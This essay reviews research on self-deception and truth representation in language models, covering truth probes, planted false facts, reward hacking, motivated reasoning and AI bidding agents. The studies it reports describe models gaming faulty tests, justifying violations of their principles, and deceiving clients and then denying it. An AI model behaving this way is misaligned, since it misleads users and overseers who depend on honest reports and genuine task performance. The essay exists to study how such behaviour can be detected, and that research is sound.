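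The researchers created the characters in four ways. The first described the character in instructions before the conversation, and the second showed the model up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life. The third was fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, in this case 300 answers in the character's voice. The fourth and most thorough, Open Character Training, trained the model to favour answers that fitted the character's outlook over its own usual answers, then trained it on the character's reflections about himself.

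For comparison, they trained other models on bad medical advice. This makes models behave badly on many unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment.

Sturgeon and colleagues scaled their truth probe so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. They also wrote a false claim into the model's side of a conversation, replied that many experts disagreed, and recorded whether the model stood by the claim. In another test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

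| Training | Rise in probe score | Stood by the claim (%) | Reasoned from the claim (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 300 answers | 0.05 | 14.2 | 34.5 |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3 | 70.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56 | 82 |

After fine-tuning, the model answered 98 per cent of questions about its identity in character. But false statements that the character believed scored only 0.43 on the probe, while true statements it believed scored 0.86. When challenged, the model often withdrew a claim while still speaking as the character, so its behaviour under pressure agreed better with the probe than with its original statement.

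Sturgeon and colleagues call this state "neither straightforwardly honest nor deceptive", because playing a character only partly shifts the model's representation of truth. It resembles Schwitzgebel's in-between believing. But 0.43 is an average over many statements, so the model might represent some as true and others as false, with none in between. For characters created by instructions alone, a simpler explanation is that the model was acting, which is neither lying nor self-deception. Gemini was probably acting too when it played a secret service agent.

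Open Character Training and emergent misalignment had deeper effects, since the models usually reasoned from the falsehoods. However, the probe scores in the table are not strictly comparable. The 0.28 covers only the two subjects that moved most, denials of historical atrocities and endorsements of people who committed them, while the percentages beside it cover 13 subjects. On some of the 13, the models' behaviour changed a lot but the probe scores barely moved, so a researcher using only a probe would have missed part of the change.

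It is also uncertain what the probe detects. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues point out that Sturgeon and colleagues presented the statements as if a user had made them, so the model might never have made them itself. Sturgeon and colleagues report similar results when they put the statements in the model's own turn. Von Klinski and colleagues instead collected 8,916 answers that three models gave either as ordinary assistants or as characters such as a flat-earther.

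Most of the earlier probes the researchers tested could tell the characters' false answers from the assistants' true ones. But the two sets of answers followed different instructions, so a probe could have been detecting the instructions instead. When the researchers put both sets after the character's instructions, the AUROCs of two probes on Llama fell from 0.86 to 0.44 and from 0.90 to 0.33, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

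Another test asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, then compared how probes rated "(13)" and "[11]". Nearly all the earlier probes tended to rate wrong answers in the right format as more truthful than correct answers in the wrong format. Such a probe could make an obedient model look sincere.

Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe partly on examples in which the instructions demanded a false answer. The probe had an AUROC of 0.98 on Llama even when both sets of answers followed the character's instructions. A model playing a flat-earther therefore still seems to represent the fact that the earth is round.

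### Facts planted by training

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make models believe false claims, such as that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, they had an AI system write 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents consistent with it. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents, mixed with ordinary web pages.

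The researchers tested whether the model used the false claim as well as repeating it. For the cake example, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in a commercial bakery, and estimate the bakery's maintenance budget. They also told the model that its training had included something false, and had another AI system argue with it over four turns.

Whether a planted fact behaved like real knowledge depended mostly on how plausible it was. The table's last column shows the result of a strict probe, which the researchers trained to find any consistent difference between planted falsehoods and true statements.

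| Planted fact | Example | Under challenge | Could the strict probe tell it from a truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's original training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS | Usually held | No |
| Event before the data ended | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf | Usually held | In two cases out of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually held | Yes |
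| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | Yes |

The result for recent events is less impressive than it looks, because the model often favoured the false version before any training. The researchers had chosen surprising news, so it was easy to believe the events had not happened.

The gravity example looks most like a dual belief. The model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. However, different questions may have brought out different things the model had learned, and it had no apparent motive to keep them separate.

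Slocum and colleagues also tried planting the facts with persuasive instructions instead of training. The models used most of these facts in their work but often gave them up when challenged. An ordinary truth probe usually scored the facts as true and could not distinguish claims a model would drop under pressure from those it would defend.

The strict probe could usually tell planted falsehoods from truths, but this does not show that the model disbelieved the falsehoods. The training documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up traces of that wording. The researchers also ran the probe on a smaller model with 40 planted facts at once, whereas most of the behavioural tests used the larger model with one fact. Agreement between the probe and those tests therefore does not show that they would agree on the same model.

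These models did not deceive themselves, because the researchers supplied the false evidence they learned from. The planted facts are still useful for testing detectors, because the more plausible ones seem to produce a single distorted belief that the researchers can prove false. When a model sincerely tells a cook to use 450°F, there is no lie for a lie detector to find, but anyone who knows the usual temperature can see the mistake in the oven code.

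Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found that a planted belief can pass tests like these without shaping what a model learns next. They studied reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting a flaw in a test, for example by ending a program before the test runs. Models that learn to do this often start behaving badly in other ways. Telling the model in its training prompts that reward hacking is acceptable can prevent this wider bad behaviour.

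Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents arguing that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debate and approved of its own examples. If it really held this belief, learning to hack should have caused little other misbehaviour. Instead, after reward training on coding problems with faulty tests, its average misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs for models that had not seen the documents.

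Jose and Stastny conclude that the documents changed what the model expressed without removing an older association between cheating and bad character. This is a problem for Hollinsworth and colleagues, who can count successful training on a claim as a reason to say the model believes it. But Jose and Stastny's test assumes that a model's beliefs control what it learns from rewards. That assumption may not hold, since a person can sincerely think white lies are harmless and still become less honest by telling them every day.

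### Rewarded choices and convenient reasons

A model that picks up a false belief from documents has no motive for holding it. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained Llama 3 8B with rewards that provided something closer to a motive. In one of their five settings, the model earned rewards for recommending a smaller benefit now over a larger one later. They then gave it written principles that required the opposite and told it to reason before answering.

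As training went on, the model broke the principles more often and wrote increasingly strained justifications. In one case, the principles favoured long-term benefit, but the model chose the immediate option and played down the later one by writing "I may not even need it in a year". A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), and the average score rose during training. One of the researchers independently rated 50 examples and gave 46 of them a score within one point of Gemini's.

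Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning, in which the model's thinking is itself biased towards a conclusion, from unfaithful reasoning, in which the text misrepresents how the model reached its answer. This resembles the difference between a single distorted belief and a lie. The experiment can't show which occurred because it recorded only the text and the recommendation. The rewards made one answer more likely, but the model may have reached that answer through biased reasoning, or settled on it first and then produced a plausible defence.

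The prompt used in the main experiment may have encouraged motivated reasoning. It told the model to say which answer it thought was right before going through the principles one by one, and a model that has just given an answer is likely to defend it. When the researchers simply told the model to follow the principles, it complied more often, although motivated reasoning still usually increased with training. Gemini was also given the principles when it rated the reasoning, so it may have rated some arguments lower because their conclusions violated the principles.

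An untrained copy of Llama 3 8B checked the answers. In a growing number of cases, it correctly marked an answer as breaking the principles when given only the answer, but approved the same answer when also given the reasoning. It had received no reward for that answer, so the text of the reasoning alone was enough to change its verdict. As in Zhang and Rand's account of self-persuasion, a one-sided argument can shift a judgement without any wish to believe the conclusion.

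Nobody checked whether the trained model had persuaded itself in the same way. A researcher could show it one of its own recommendations in a new conversation, without the reasoning, and ask it to predict whether an independent judge would say the recommendation followed the principles. If the model predicted a violation, it could evidently recognise one. If it predicted approval and an untrained copy predicted a violation, the rewards would have distorted its judgement as well as its choice.

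Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, studied bias from hints. They gave three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favoured answer A. They looked for cases in which a model changed its answer to match the hint but did not mention the hint in its reasoning. A probe applied to the model's activations before it wrote any reasoning could predict these cases about as well as GPT-5 nano could from the full reasoning. A probe applied after the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano.

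This suggests that something in place before the reasoning started often influenced the answer. But the first probe may have detected uncertainty, since an unsure model is easier to sway. An expert's opinion is also evidence, so a model that follows it has not necessarily deceived itself, even if its explanation leaves out the real reason. Probing Howe and Carroll's models this way would be more informative, because a reward for choosing an answer is not evidence that the answer is right.

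### Agents that deny deceiving

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) claim to have found rationalisation and self-deception in competing AI agents. Pairs of agents bid for contracts, and each agent had a private profile of its abilities. In one example, a client needs a website within 14 days, and one bidder is a junior developer who needs 21. One copy of GPT-4o chose the winner, and another, which could see the private profiles, checked the bids for deception.

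In the "evolution", each agent reviewed a bidding session and then rewrote its own instructions once. The models' weights did not change. Even before this, the six models deceived the client in 84 to 94 per cent of single-turn sessions when the prompt neither allowed nor forbade deception.

The claim of self-deception depends on whether the agents admitted what they had done. Agents that revised their instructions freely, or with advice to be honest, admitted every deception that GPT-4o found. Among agents advised to use deception and treat ethics as secondary to winning, Gemini admitted only 67 per cent of its deceptions and Qwen 70 per cent. Ying and colleagues suggest that a conflict between safety training and the drive to win made these agents overlook their own dishonesty.

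But the researchers had just encouraged these agents to deceive, and an agent that lies to a client may also lie about having lied. The agent may also use a narrower definition of deception than GPT-4o did. This part of the study covered only ten scenarios and three models and did not examine activations.

The examples of rationalisation do not show self-deception either, because the agents made excuses for misleading someone but still acknowledged doing it. Gemini wrote of one false claim, "While this is deceptive, it was a necessary strategic move". Kimi called its misleading statements bluffing and described this as normal in bargaining.

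A better test would be for the client to offer the junior developer the job on condition that it pays a heavy penalty for every day past the fourteenth. An agent trying to make money should accept if it has come to believe its own bid, and refuse or ask for more time if it still relies on its private profile.

### Probes and choices in the same model

The table shows what each study recorded and how well the measures agreed.

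| Study | What the model said | Internal measure | What the model did | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sturgeon and colleagues | Claims made in character | Truth probe | Defended claims and reasoned from them | Good for light role-play, where the probe and behaviour both contradicted the claims; weaker for emergent misalignment |
| Slocum and colleagues | Answers about planted facts | Ordinary and strict truth probes | Used the facts in tasks | Good for plausible facts planted by training; poor for obvious errors |
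| Jose and Stastny | Approval of reward hacking | None | Behaved worse after learning to hack | Poor |
| Howe and Carroll | Reasons for a recommendation | None | Made the recommendation | The reasons supported the choice, but both went against the principles |
| Mirtaheri and Belkin | Reasons for an answer | Probe for the hint's influence | Chose an answer | The probe detected an influence that the reasons omitted |
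| Ying and colleagues | Admissions and denials of deception | None | Made deceptive bids | Good, except after advice to deceive |

No published experiment appears to have used both a truth probe and a bet to test a model with a distorted belief. Slocum and colleagues' tasks come close, but the model lost nothing if its oven code was wrong, so a model that was merely going along with its training documents could have written the same code as one that believed them.

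The closest comparison of internal detectors with actions involves lying. Cooney and colleagues trained models to deny beliefs they still acted on, and detectors based on activations or answer probabilities often failed to catch the lies. A judge that read the models' private reasoning was 82 per cent accurate, partly because the researchers had used that reasoning to confirm the hidden beliefs. But a user could have noticed the hidden belief about gender from the French verb forms alone.

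Researchers could use the same approach to study a belief that a model has distorted for itself. They could reward one copy of a model for telling users that cakes bake best at 450°F, then let it choose which documents to learn from next. A second, unrewarded copy would choose from the same documents. If the first copy picked more documents supporting 450°F than the second did, the reward would have biased its search for evidence, much as Mele's account of self-deception requires.

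The researchers could then probe both copies and have them bet on which temperature most cookbooks recommend. If the rewarded copy recommended 450°F to users but bet on 350°F, it would still have the accurate information and use it when betting. If it bet on 450°F and the probe also scored that claim as true, it would look like a person with a single distorted belief. But it might also bet on 450°F only because the reward had taught it to favour that number. To check, the researchers would need bets that never mention the temperature, such as whether a cake will burn in an oven with a broken dial.
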